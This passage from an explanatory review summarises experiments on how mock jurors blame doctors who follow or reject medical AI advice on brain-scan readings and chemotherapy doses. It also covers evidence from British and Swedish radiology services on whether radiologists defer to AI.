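Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may matter as much as the error rates. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When she had read the scan only once, with the AI's result visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) reports that the study has since appeared in Nature Health.

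That is about the level of blame in the first experiment when the AI had missed the bleed too, so reading the scan before seeing the AI's result could remove most of the incentive to defer. Kempt and Nagel also recommend reading first, for other reasons. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, but the radiologist who read first also read twice, so the experiment can't show whether participants gave her credit for independence or for taking more trouble.

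### Accepting or rejecting a recommended treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied a disagreement about treatment. In March 2020, a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

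Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries. The table gives the average ratings and, for the 2020 experiment, the size of each group in brackets.

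| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 (401) | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 (284) | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave the larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 (360) | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the larger dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 (311) | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

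In 2020, American adults rated a dose 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI supported it, whether or not the dose was standard. They rated the standard dose only 0.68 points more reasonable than the nonstandard one, so they cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether she had followed normal practice. By 2023, the effect of the AI's support was 0.42 points, about a third as large.

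A doctor can't choose what the AI recommends, only whether to accept it, so the relevant comparison is between accepting and rejecting the same advice. Rejecting a recommendation for the standard dose lowered the doctor's rating in every sample. When the AI recommended the larger dose, she gained little or nothing by accepting, and participants in the three later samples rated the two decisions about equally. Doctors therefore have a strong self-protective reason to defer when the AI's advice is conventional, but a weak one when it is unusual. Most confident disagreements about a diagnosis fit neither case, since neither melanoma nor seborrhoeic keratosis, for example, is the "standard" answer.

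Participants gave ratings, not verdicts, so we can't tell from an average of 3.87 how many jurors would have found against the doctor. Tobia and colleagues also excluded 693 people, about a third of the sample, who failed questions checking that they had understood the story. A real court can't exclude jurors for misunderstanding the case, although the results held when the study included everyone.

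In both sets of experiments, participants read a short text and answered alone, without expert testimony or jury deliberation. Either could enlarge the difference in blame or remove it. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

Every patient in these stories was harmed, because otherwise there would be no lawsuit. The experiments therefore leave out doctors who saved a patient by overruling the system. Tobia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice might make a doctor easier to defend afterwards, but that if she is extremely confident the advice will harm her patient, she should reject it if the harm is likely enough. She can't learn from the verdicts whether her confidence is justified, because the researchers decided in advance who was right.

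### Whether doctors act on the fear of blame

There is less evidence that the threat of blame changes what doctors do. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* examined the introduction of a program that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Before the introduction, the radiologists' main legal and ethical worry was liability. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with the program at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the program could not. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists recalled fewer than one in twenty of the women whom only the AI had flagged, far fewer than one would expect if fear of blame were making them defer.

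Both examples come from public screening or hospital services in Europe, and an American radiologist who expects to face a jury may behave differently. Patients in the British evaluation thought people would tolerate fewer mistakes as they came to expect more of the software.
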